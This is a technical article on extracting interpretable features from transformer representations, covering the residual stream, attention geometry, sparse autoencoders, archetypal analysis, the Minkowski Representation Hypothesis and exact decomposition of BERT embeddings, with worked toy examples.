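# Using Transformer Architecture to Extract Interpretable Features from Representations

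## What is a transformer representation made of, and what does factoring it mean?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens into a sequence of vectors. In a language model the tokens are words or parts of words, and in a vision transformer they are patches of an image. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the architecture in 2017, and it now underlies nearly all large language models and many image models. The vector for one token at one layer is that token's representation, or activation. A language model predicts the next token from the last of these vectors, the final representation.

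A representation can have hundreds to tens of thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate rarely corresponds to something a person could name. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, therefore try to rewrite each vector as a combination of parts with recognisable meanings, such as "the word is a verb" or "the passage is about a bridge". These parts are called features, or concepts. Most extraction methods use only the finished vectors. But a transformer builds those vectors by repeated addition, and anyone who can run the model can record every term of the sum. Other methods use these terms as well, though how much this helps is still unsettled.

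### One token's path through the model

The model's embedding matrix has one row for every token in its vocabulary, and the row for the token at position $i$ becomes the starting vector $x_i^0$. Each layer then adds two vectors to it, first the output of a set of attention heads and then the output of a small feedforward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. The total itself never passes through a non-linear function, so whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later component adds its negative.

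Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the head. The matrix $W_V$ maps it to a smaller value vector, often with 64 or 128 dimensions, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the value vector back to full width. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to one over $j$, so the head returns a weighted average of the projected value vectors. In a language model that generates text from left to right, $j$ runs only over positions up to $i$.

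Two further matrices, for queries and keys, produce the weights:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector and the softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total. A head thus splits into two parts. The query-key (QK) matrices determine where it attends, and the output-value (OV) matrices determine what it copies from there.

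This split makes attention much easier to analyse. Record the weights $a_{ij}$ from one run and treat them as constants. If every input vector $x_j$ now changes by some $y_j$, the output becomes

$$\sum_j a_{ij}(x_j + y_j)W_VW_O = \sum_j a_{ij}x_jW_VW_O + \sum_j a_{ij}y_jW_VW_O ,$$

which is the old output plus the same formula applied to the change. The head is then linear in its inputs. It is not linear when the weights are free to move, because the same vectors also enter the softmax. The frozen version describes one run exactly, then, but it cannot predict where the head would attend on a different input.

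The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the usual textbook description, which stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, because that matrix can be split into one block per head. The MLP then multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number to get the neuron activations, and multiplies these by a second matrix. Its output is also a weighted sum, in which the neuron activations weight the rows of the second matrix.

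Modern models apply layer normalisation to each vector before it enters a block. The original form subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. In the formulas above, $x_j$ is the vector after this step. Only the division is non-linear, because the standard deviation depends on the vector itself. If the standard deviation is held at its recorded value, the operation reduces to a matrix multiplication plus a constant and can be folded into the weights of the next block. Llama 2 and other current language models use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. It is also linear when that divisor is held fixed.

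After $L$ layers, and before any last normalisation, the final representation is

$$x_i^L = x_i^0 + \sum_{l,h}\text{head}^{l,h}(i) + \sum_l \text{MLP}^l(i).$$

For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, that makes 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms. Their sum is exact, but the terms are not independent, because a late head's contribution depends on what earlier components have added to the stream.

### Two heads in two dimensions

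Suppose that representations have two coordinates and that a token attends to three positions. For head A, the three value vectors after the output matrix are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its output is

0.5 · (0, 0) + 0.3 · (1, 0) + 0.2 · (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.2).

Head B has projected values (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so its output is (−0.1, −0.1). The attention block sums the two heads' outputs and adds the result, (0.2, 0.1), to the residual stream.

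Head A shows the effect of freezing the weights. If every vector entering the head doubles and the weights stay fixed, the output doubles to (0.6, 0.4). If the softmax runs again instead, each score is four times as large, since the query and the key have both doubled, and the weights move to about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The output is then roughly (0.22, 0.04), which is smaller than it was before the inputs doubled.

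Each head's output lies in the triangle whose corners are its three projected values. These corners depend on the prompt's token vectors, so they change from one prompt to another. Attention therefore differs from factorisation, where all the data share one set of parts.

### Factorisation and its constraints

To factor representations, a researcher runs many inputs through the model, collects $n$ vectors of width $d$, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $X$. The aim is to find two matrices with

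$$X \approx ZD .$$

$D$ is the dictionary, with $k$ rows called atoms, each a vector of width $d$. $Z$ holds the codes, and its row $i$ gives the amount of each atom used to rebuild the $i$-th representation. The usual fit minimises the sum of squared errors $\|X - ZD\|_F^2$. Without constraints, this problem has infinitely many equally good solutions, because any invertible remixing of the atoms can be undone in the codes. A method's constraints therefore express its assumptions about the data. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) presents several well-known techniques as this problem under different constraints, and the table adds two related techniques.

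| Method | Codes $Z$ | Dictionary $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | free |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | free | atoms orthogonal, of unit length |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | non-negative | non-negative |
| Semi-NMF | non-negative | free |
| Archetypal analysis | non-negative, each row sums to one | each atom a weighted average of data points |
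| Sparse autoencoder | non-negative, few non-zero entries, computed by a small network | free, usually with far more atoms than dimensions |

In NMF, parts can only add and never cancel, so each atom has to be something present in the data. Lee and Seung (1999) used it on photographs of faces and obtained features that people could interpret. However, NMF requires $X$ itself to be non-negative. Residual-stream vectors have coordinates of both signs, as head B's output does, so plain NMF cannot factor them. Semi-NMF keeps the codes non-negative but lets the atoms point in any direction. Ding and colleagues proposed it in 2008 for data of mixed sign, according to *Curvature Corrected Nonnegative Manifold Data Factorization* (2025). With semi-NMF, a feature can be absent or present to some degree but never negatively present, and two atoms can still point in opposite directions.

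Archetypal analysis is based on a stronger geometric claim, that every observation is a blend of a few extreme cases. Cutler and Breiman published the method in 1994, after work on ozone simulations that often took 24 hours to compute a single day, so researchers had to pick a few prototypical days. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) describes each data point as approximately a convex mixture of archetypes (a weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to one) and each archetype as a convex mixture of data points. With two or more archetypes, the best fit places them on the boundary of the data's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every point. Fitted to images of the handwritten digit 9 with three archetypes, the method returns a narrow upright nine, a narrow slanted one and a wide upright one, and describes every other nine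 as a mixture of these. NMF, by contrast, doesn't guarantee that its atoms resemble real data. Outliers are also found at the extremes, and Alcacer and colleagues list them among the method's practical problems, along with the lack of a clear rule for choosing the number of archetypes.

Archetypal codes, like attention weights, are nonnegative and sum to one. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a token's representation is a sum of several convex mixtures, since each attention head outputs one and the heads' outputs add. This resemblance alone is not enough to support the proposal, because a head's value vectors change with the input and archetypes do not.

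### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

The most common methods in language-model research instead assume that a network represents each meaningful property as a direction in activation space. Under this linear representation hypothesis, a representation is approximately a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can also represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, but it can contain far more that are nearly orthogonal, and the interference between features stays small if few are active at once.

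Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, share one number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ indicates the first feature and a negative $h$ the second. The scheme fails only when both features are active and cancel to zero, which has probability $p^2$. Because this is rare at $p = 0.05$, a non-linear decoder that keeps the positive part of $h$ for the first feature and of $-h$ for the second recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout never recovers more than 50%.

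The structure of transformers also gives a reason to expect crowding. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25, the number of neurons that have added to the residual stream is a hundred times its number of dimensions. This suggests that space in the residual stream is scarce, but it doesn't show which directions the model uses.

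If the two hypotheses hold, recovering features becomes a factorisation problem with more atoms than dimensions, in which each activation uses only a few atoms. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) was an early study to treat transformers this way. Yun and colleagues modelled each activation of a pretrained 12-layer BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, as $x = \Phi\alpha + \epsilon$, where $\Phi$ is a dictionary, $\alpha$ is a sparse non-negative code and $\epsilon$ is a small error. They fitted one dictionary to the activations of all layers together because each layer adds to what came before, so a part that appears early should still be there later.

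One of the dictionary's atoms represents "left" used as a verb. At layer 0, its activation was no higher for the verb than for other uses of the word. The two had begun to separate at layer 2, and at layer 4 the activation alone nearly separated them. A classifier using only that activation reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 96.5% on the Brown corpus, which has part-of-speech labels. A BERT model fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging scored 96.3%. This comparison is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole, because it covers one word and the atom was chosen for fitting that word. Still, the method learned the atom without any grammatical labels. Other atoms responded to larger patterns, such as runs of adjectives, which they began to detect at layer 4 and detected reliably at layer 8.

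Yun and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem to find each code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the solver with a single learned layer, which makes very large dictionaries affordable. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this form for an activation $x$ and $F$ features:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_{i}\cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_{i}.$$

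The first equation is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active by a positive amount. The second is the decoder, whose vectors $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ are the atoms. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average over many tokens of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. Without the factor $\|W^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2$, training could reduce the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking each activation and lengthening the matching atom. Later designs control sparsity more directly. For instance, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

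Researchers usually judge an SAE by its L0, which is the average number of active features per token, and its fraction of variance unexplained. The latter is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared deviation of the activations from their mean. Each is easy to improve at the expense of the other, so neither is very informative alone. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and at most 35% of the variance was unexplained. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in text and to images of it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

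Good scores on both measures do not show that the atoms are the model's own features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The atoms can also change from one training run to the next. Fel and colleagues retrained a TopK SAE on DINOv2, a vision transformer, changing only the random seed. After they matched the atoms of two runs as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity was around 0.5, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries.

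Their remedy, borrowed from archetypal analysis, forces every atom to be a convex combination of real activations. In their tests, this made repeat runs agree far better. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) disputes that the constraint caused this agreement. Every archetypal run in the original tests began from the same dictionary, so the runs agreed before training started. With random starting points on Pythia-160m, a small language model, two archetypal runs ended about 0.35 apart in cosine distance, compared with 0.17 for two ordinary runs. This result comes from one setting, but it removes the main evidence that the constraint itself makes dictionaries reproducible.

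### What information an extraction method may use

The methods described so far all apply to a trained model whose weights stay fixed. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) call these methods post hoc in *Interpreto*, a paper on a software library for explaining language models, to distinguish them from models that have concepts built in. Their standard procedure is to cut the model at one point, collect the activations there, fit a dictionary to them, and then look for a description of each atom and for its influence on the output.

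Post hoc decomposition, in a narrower sense, means a factorisation that sees only those activations and nothing of how the model computed them. Structure-aware extraction works on the same trained model but may also use attention weights, the separate outputs of heads, weight matrices, or activations from several layers. (Transcoders, sparse networks that imitate what a layer computes, belong with these methods because they need both the layer's input and its output.)

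In the two-head example, a post hoc method receives only the vector (0.2, 0.1). If its dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the sparsest non-negative code is 0.2 of the first atom and 0.1 of the second. This code reconstructs the vector exactly but doesn't show that head B subtracted 0.1 from each coordinate. A method that also receives the head outputs starts from (0.3, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.1) and, given the attention weights, can trace each output back to particular tokens. The outputs still need interpreting, because each is a vector that may mix many features.

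The two approaches overlap somewhat. Yun and colleagues built their dictionary from every layer of BERT, motivated by the residual stream. But the dictionary codes each vector separately and doesn't use the fact that a given vector at layer 8 was computed from a particular vector at layer 4.

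## Can the final representation alone reveal its parts?

In the two-head example, a sparse code rebuilt the vector (0.2, 0.1) exactly but missed that head B had subtracted something. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of the vision transformer DINOv2 by Fel and colleagues (ICLR 2026), makes a general argument about this kind of failure. It argues that if a transformer forms its representations by adding convex mixtures, the final vectors can usually be split into parts in more than one way, and a method that uses only those vectors cannot determine which split the model used. The argument is solid for the geometry of one attention block on one input but much weaker for the final representation. There is also a partial reply in defense of sparse coding.

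### From one head to a sum of polytopes

For a fixed input, an attention head has a fixed set of value vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$. Its output is a weighted average of these vectors, so it lies in their convex hull, which is a polytope (a triangle, a cube or a higher-dimensional analogue).

Fel and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the query can produce any list of attention scores, up to a constant added to every score, which the softmax ignores, then the head can reach every point inside the hull and come arbitrarily close to its boundary. They call this condition mild, but DINOv2-B, the model they study, cannot meet it as stated. Each image gives 261 tokens, so a head computes 261 scores for each reading token, but a query has only 64 coordinates. Even with the added constant, the scores can vary in at most 65 dimensions. The output still lies in the hull, because that result doesn't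 depend on the condition, but the proof doesn't show how much of the hull a real head can reach.

The output matrix next carries the values into the residual stream. Since the weights sum to one, an affine map moves the corners of the polytope and leaves the weights as they were:

$$\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j v_j\Big)W + b = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(v_jW + b).$$

Then the heads' outputs add. Taking one point from each of several sets and adding them, in every possible combination, gives the Minkowski sum of the sets, written with the symbol $\oplus$. The output $y$ of an attention block with $H$ heads therefore satisfies

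$$y \in \bigoplus_{h=1}^{H} \text{conv}(V_h W_O^h),$$

where $V_h$ holds the values of head $h$ and "conv" stands for the convex hull.

When an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, its output lies near a corner of its polytope, at that token's value vector. Fel and colleagues give an upper bound on the distance between the output and that corner. With three tokens and a top score 5 above the other two, the bound is about 1.3% of the polytope's diameter.

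### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

Up to this point the polytopes belong to a single input. The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis (MRH) is a bolder claim about all the activations of a layer together. Let $X$ be the set of these activations. Take a fixed collection of archetypes, far more than there are dimensions, and divide it into $m$ groups called tiles. Let $P_i$ be the convex hull of the archetypes in tile $i$. The ICLR version of the definition has three conditions:

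- **Sum:** $X = P_1 \oplus \dots \oplus P_m$.
- **Sparse mixture:** every activation is a sum of convex mixtures from only a few of the $m$ tiles, with one mixture per active tile.
- **Blocks:** if the rows of $Z$ are the codes of many activations, the matrix $Z^\top Z$, which records how strongly archetypes are active together, has blocks that match the tiles.

Their example is a token from a picture of a rabbit. One tile might hold archetypal animals, another positions in the image, and a third depths. The token's vector would be the sum of one mixture from each tile.

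A concept is then a landmark or a region around it, rather than an unbounded direction as in the linear representation hypothesis. This affects steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's vector to change what a model does. If concepts are landmarks, steering should stop helping once the activation reaches one. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering with SAE features often levels off or backfires at high strengths. But there could be a simpler explanation, since any large enough push takes an activation outside the range on which later layers were trained.

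As of May 2026, the preprint version has only the sum and sparse-mixture conditions. In it, Fel and colleagues treat blocks as implied by the tiles, although one passage still refers to a "criterion (iii)". They also describe the MRH as a refinement of the linear representation hypothesis.

The two remaining conditions are hard to reconcile. A Minkowski sum takes a point from every polytope, while each code may use only a few. Even if an inactive tile contributes zero, the full sum still contains points to which all the tiles contribute, and most of those will have no short code. The preprint's text adds that different inputs may select different tiles, so the activations form a union of smaller Minkowski sums. This removes the conflict, but it is a weaker claim than the equation in the definition.

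### One hexagon, two sets of parts

Heads A and B show that a sum doesn't always reveal its parts. Head A's triangle has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and head B's has corners (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Adding every point of one triangle to every point of the other gives a hexagon with vertices (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1).

The same hexagon is also the Minkowski sum of three line segments, which run from (0, 0) to (1, 0), from (0, −1) to (0, 0), and from (0, 0) to (−1, 1). An analyst who knew the hexagon perfectly could therefore describe the model as two parts with three options each or as three parts with two options each. The recorded output (0.2, 0.1) fits both descriptions. It equals (0.3, 0.2) from head A plus (−0.1, −0.1) from head B, and it also equals 0.3 · (1, 0) + 0 · (0, −1) + 0.1 · (−1, 1).

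Knowing the two triangles helps only partly. The point (0, 0) can come from any output of head A, because head B's triangle contains its negative. For example, both heads could output (0, 0), or head A could output (1, 0) and head B (−1, 0). Every point inside the hexagon comes from infinitely many pairs of head outputs, and only points on the boundary come from a single pair. Recording the two head outputs during the run shows which pair produced the point.

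For the general case, Fel and colleagues use the support function $h_C(u)$, the largest value of $u\cdot x$ over all points $x$ in a set $C$. It measures how far the set extends in direction $u$. Support functions add when sets add, so splitting a set amounts to writing its support function as a sum of other support functions. In their proof, they take any sublinear function $s$ between 0 and $h_X$ (every support function is sublinear) and split $h_X$ into $s$ and $h_X - s$.

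The proof has a gap because it does not check that the remainder $h_X - s$ is also sublinear, as it must be. Sublinearity requires, among other things, that the remainder's value at $u+v$ never exceed the sum of its values at $u$ and $v$. Head A's triangle is a counterexample. Its support function is $\max(0,u_1,u_2)$, and that of its bottom edge is $\max(0,u_1)$. The difference is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, 0), but 1 at the sum of those points, (0, 1). The bottom edge is therefore not a Minkowski summand of the triangle. A triangle splits only into smaller copies of itself.

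The proposition claims that decompositions are "generally" non-unique, which is trivially true of every polytope if such shrunken copies are allowed. The paper's worked example is nearly as harmless, since it cuts one side of a rectangle into two shorter parallel segments, which is unlikely to mislead anyone about the directions involved. The hexagon is more troubling because its two decompositions differ in both the shapes and the number of their parts. How often real representations resemble the hexagon more than the triangle is an open question.

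Fel and colleagues propose to address this by looking inside the model. The ICLR version says that "intermediate signals (attention weights, per-head outputs)" and architectural structure "may render the factorization tractable". The preprint names attention weights and activations from earlier layers. Neither version includes a method for using these signals. The ICLR version's closing discussion concludes more firmly that, if the hypothesis is true, extracting concepts from single layers is insufficient.

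### From one block to a whole transformer

In the theorem about heads, the corners of each polytope are value vectors, which change with the input, whereas the hypothesis about layers (the MRH) requires one fixed set of archetypes for all images. Suppose that on a second prompt head A's values, after the output matrix, are (2, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 1). Its outputs over both prompts fill two separate triangles, whose union is not convex. The convex hull of the six corners contains points, such as (1.5, 0), that the head produced on neither prompt. Training might still push the values of many inputs towards a few shared points, but that would be an empirical finding about the model, not a consequence of the softmax.

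Attention is also only part of the sum. The rest comes from the MLPs, whose neuron activations need not be positive or sum to one, and from everything earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Fel and colleagues ask how elementwise non-linearities affect the geometry, but the lemmas that follow cover only attention.

For a single attention block, the problem can be easier than the hexagon suggests. In DINOv2-B, the 12 heads of width 64 add up to the model's width of 768, so the output matrix that combines them is square. If that matrix is invertible, anyone who knows the weights can multiply the block's output by the inverse to recover every head's result without having recorded it. This fails in the toy example because both heads write to the same two dimensions. A matrix inverse also can't separate the parts of the final representation, which adds the outputs of 12 attention blocks and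 12 MLPs to an embedding in the same 768 dimensions.

Recorded signals do separate the parts, and the split into heads and source tokens is exact once the attention weights are known. The result is a list of terms such as "0.3 times the projected value of patch 73". But each projected value is a dense, unlabeled vector computed by all the layers before it, so it still needs interpreting.

### The evidence from DINOv2

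The experiments began from the linear representation hypothesis. Fel and colleagues trained an archetypal SAE, which builds every atom from real activations, on 1.4 million ImageNet images. It has 32,000 atoms, uses 8 per token and explains more than 88% of the variance.

Many of the dictionary's features are easy to interpret. The 50 that matter most for image segmentation all fire along the borders of objects. For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important features is an "Elsewhere" feature, which fires on the tokens around an object but not on the object itself, and stops firing when the researchers mask the object out. Features useful for judging depth fall into groups that respond to perspective lines, shadows or changes of texture. Hundreds of features fire only on the register tokens, four extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch, and respond to properties of the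 whole picture such as lighting or motion blur. Finding these features didn't require head outputs or attention weights. A dictionary can evidently be informative even if it isn't the only possible one.

Other observations fit less well with a picture of sparse, nearly orthogonal directions. Three features fire across the entire dataset and encode whether a token lies on the left, right or bottom. Some atoms come in nearly opposite pairs, such as those for white and black shirts. Overall, the atoms overlap more than random vectors would. Within one image, the tokens form a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even after the researchers remove the directions that encode position. The MRH is an attempt to explain these observations. Fel and colleagues looked for signs of each condition in last-layer tokens from the ImageNet validation set.

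For the sum condition, they compared straight lines between tokens with paths through a graph that links each token to its nearest neighbours. The straight lines quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while the graph paths stayed close to the data. They interpret the graph paths as walks along the faces of the head polytopes. The straight-line result fits the hypothesis poorly, because a Minkowski sum of convex polytopes is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. A union of polytopes would fit the result better, as would a convex set that the data fill very unevenly, and many other curved shapes would also produce it. The comparison also favoured the graph paths, because they move from one real token to the next.

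They then compared archetypal analysis with the SAE. With about ten archetypes per image, archetypal analysis reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the SAE, even though it confines every reconstruction to the convex hull of the data. But the SAE used one dictionary for all images, whereas archetypal analysis fitted new archetypes to each image's 261 tokens. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components would reconstruct the same tokens at least as accurately. The comparison therefore shows that one image's tokens lie near a low-dimensional flat subspace, but not that convex mixtures are the right description inside it. It also does not test a sum of polytopes, because it fits only one polytope per image.

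The archetypal codes showed bright blocks of co-active archetypes after the researchers clustered them. Clustering tends to create blocks by placing similar rows next to each other, so these blocks mean little without a shuffled baseline. By contrast, the spectrum of the SAE codes' co-activation matrix decayed smoothly, with no gaps that would indicate separate groups.

Fel and colleagues call the evidence observational and specific to DINOv2-B, and accept that several other geometries could produce the same patterns. They leave the most direct test, checking whether the blocks correspond to individual heads, to future work.

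### What sparsity can identify

The non-identifiability argument uses only the shape of the activation set, but data also include how often each point occurs. Suppose heads A and B always attend to a single token, chosen uniformly and independently for each head. Their sum is (0, 0) in 3 of 9 cases. If the same hexagon comes from three segments, with one end of each chosen independently at random, the sum is (0, 0) in 2 of 8 cases. Enough samples would distinguish the two descriptions if the analyst can assume independence. Assumptions about how parts are used can therefore make the parts identifiable when the shape alone does not, and sparse coding relies on an assumption of this kind.

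Start with a known dictionary in which any $2k$ atoms are linearly independent. If two codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries rebuilt the same vector, their difference would combine at most $2k$ atoms into zero, which is impossible. The sparse code is therefore unique, even when there are many more atoms than dimensions. Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that low coherence is enough to guarantee this. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms, uniqueness holds whenever

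$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

As a baseline in the DINOv2 study, Fel and colleagues used an optimiser to spread 32,000 vectors as evenly as it could in 768 dimensions, and reached a coherence of about 0.066. At that coherence, the formula guarantees unique codes for up to 8 active atoms, the number their SAE allows. But the SAE's own dictionary contains nearly opposite atoms, so its $\mu$ is close to 1 and the formula guarantees unique codes for at most one active atom.

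A code that fails this test may still be unambiguous, because the condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Shi and colleagues describe a better guarantee for dictionaries that roughly preserve the length of every sparse code, a property called restricted isometry. The number of dimensions then only has to grow like $k\log(F/k)$ for $F$ features. They also give a cautionary example of three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. These are spread as widely as a plane allows, but they sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish "all three equally active" from "none active".

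In practice the dictionary is also unknown, which makes the problem harder. The features have to appear in the data in enough different combinations. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The architecture could in principle help here, since different heads may write the two features. Shi and colleagues report both positive and negative theoretical results for SAEs. Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that a variant recovers the true features if the activations follow a certain generative model, while Cui and colleagues (2025) found that in the settings they analysed, the best possible SAE recovers them only if they are extremely sparse. Nobody can check these conditions directly on a language model, because they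 concern the features the SAE is supposed to find.

Repeated training gives an indirect check, because two runs would agree if the data determined one dictionary and training found it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP in the language model Llama 3 8B, runs with different seeds shared only 30% of the features. They found such disagreement in several layers of three models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs. ReLU SAEs with the penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model really uses.

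This result is consistent with the uniqueness theorems. Training an SAE is a non-convex problem, so two runs may end in different local minima even though a single best dictionary exists. If the dictionary is too small for all the real features, each run may also learn a different subset of them. Either way, most of the features in a trained SAE might not have appeared with another seed.

A further control replaces the trained transformer with a randomly initialised one, which has learned nothing. If SAE scores stayed equally high, they could not be evidence of learned features. According to Shi and colleagues, the result depends on the measure. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a chess-playing transformer, where the true state of the board is known. These SAEs captured much more of the board than SAEs trained on a random transformer. On language models, one benchmark score was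 higher for the random model. This score measures how selectively removing a few SAE features damages a classifier for one concept. The benchmark's creators caution against reading much into this result, since classifiers on the random model start from much lower accuracy.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained transformer and restricted the SAE instead, holding its directions at or near their random starting values. A language model's descriptions of these features predicted their activity with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of causal editing, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. But Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs with a frozen decoder were markedly worse at controlling the circuit a model uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence. So SAEs do learn something about the model, but what they learn hardly changes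 their results on several popular scores.

### When parts have subspaces of their own

The parts of a representation are easier to recover if they occupy separate subspaces. If head A writes only to the first coordinate and head B only to the second, projecting the sum onto each axis returns each head's contribution. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) asked when training leads to this arrangement in *Transformers learn factored representations*.

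The data came from five hidden processes running side by side, each with three latent dimensions. At every step, the five outputs combined into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in a token revealed that it had five components. To predict the next token, a model has to track what the text so far implies about the state of each process. It can track the processes jointly, with a coordinate for every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or separately, with two dimensions for each process, which takes 10. Tracking them separately loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the token is known, each process's state evolves independently of the others.

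A small transformer with 4 layers and a width of 120 learned the separate version. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in its residual stream, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Wider models with ample room for the joint version behaved similarly. Shai and colleagues located each process's subspace by varying that process while holding the other four fixed. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total, while all the data together occupied 12, so the subspaces were nearly orthogonal but overlapped slightly.

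The same thing happened at first even when it reduced accuracy. Another experiment replaced some of the real tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five processes depend on each other. At every noise level, the models' representations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% of the tokens randomised, they stayed near that number, and with more noise they later expanded to recover the lost information. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias toward separate parts, though not one unique to transformers, since recurrent networks also showed it to some extent.

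The representation closely resembles the MRH for three of the processes. A belief about a three-state process is a set of three probabilities, which is a point in a triangle, and the representation is a sum of such points from nearly orthogonal planes. Unlike head polytopes, these triangles are the same for every input. They also do not belong to heads, because the separation was already present in the token embeddings, before any attention.

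These are small models trained on artificial sequences. Shai and colleagues could find the planes because they had written the processes themselves and could vary one at a time. Nobody has a list of the underlying factors for a model trained on ordinary text, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that finding the subspaces without one will require new tools.

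## How far can a representation be split exactly into heads, layers and tokens?

Splitting a final representation into the recorded contributions of layers, heads and source tokens takes no training. Researchers have used this split to label the heads of image models, to remove a misleading cue from a classifier and to locate objects in pictures. But these contributions still need interpreting, and they leave out part of what each component does.

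### Four terms for BERT

In *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), Mickus, Paperno and Constant write BERT's vector for a token as

$$e_t = i_t + h_t + f_t + c_t .$$

The term $i_t$ comes from the input embedding, $h_t$ from all the attention heads, $f_t$ from all the MLPs, and $c_t$ from the model's learned bias vectors.

BERT needs some extra care because it applies layer normalisation to the residual stream itself after every addition, whereas most newer models normalise only the copy that enters a block. Each normalisation in BERT therefore rescales everything already in the stream. Mickus and colleagues record the standard deviation that each normalisation divides by, and then treat it as a constant. BERT-base has 24 attention and MLP sublayers. If sublayer $k$ outputs $y_k$, its contribution to the final vector is

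$$\frac{g_k\odot g_{k+1}\odot\dots\odot g_{24}}{s_k\, s_{k+1}\cdots s_{24}}\odot y_k ,$$

where $s$ is a recorded standard deviation, $g$ is the learned vector that rescales each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The means that normalisation subtracts go into $c_t$. The four terms matched BERT's real embeddings to within $10^{-7}$.

To compare the terms, Mickus and colleagues take the dot product of each one with the total and divide by the total's squared length, which gives shares that sum to one. A share can be negative or greater than one. In the two-head example, head A's output (0.3, 0.2) has a share of 1.6 in the total (0.2, 0.1), and head B's has a share of −0.6.

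In BERT, the input's share falls to 0.045 by the last layer. Attention's average share never exceeds 0.3, while the MLPs' share is 0.4 or more in most layers. Part of this gap may arise because an MLP's output passes through one fewer normalisation than the attention output of the same layer. The biases make up as much as 23% of the output embedding, although they carry little information about the particular sentence.

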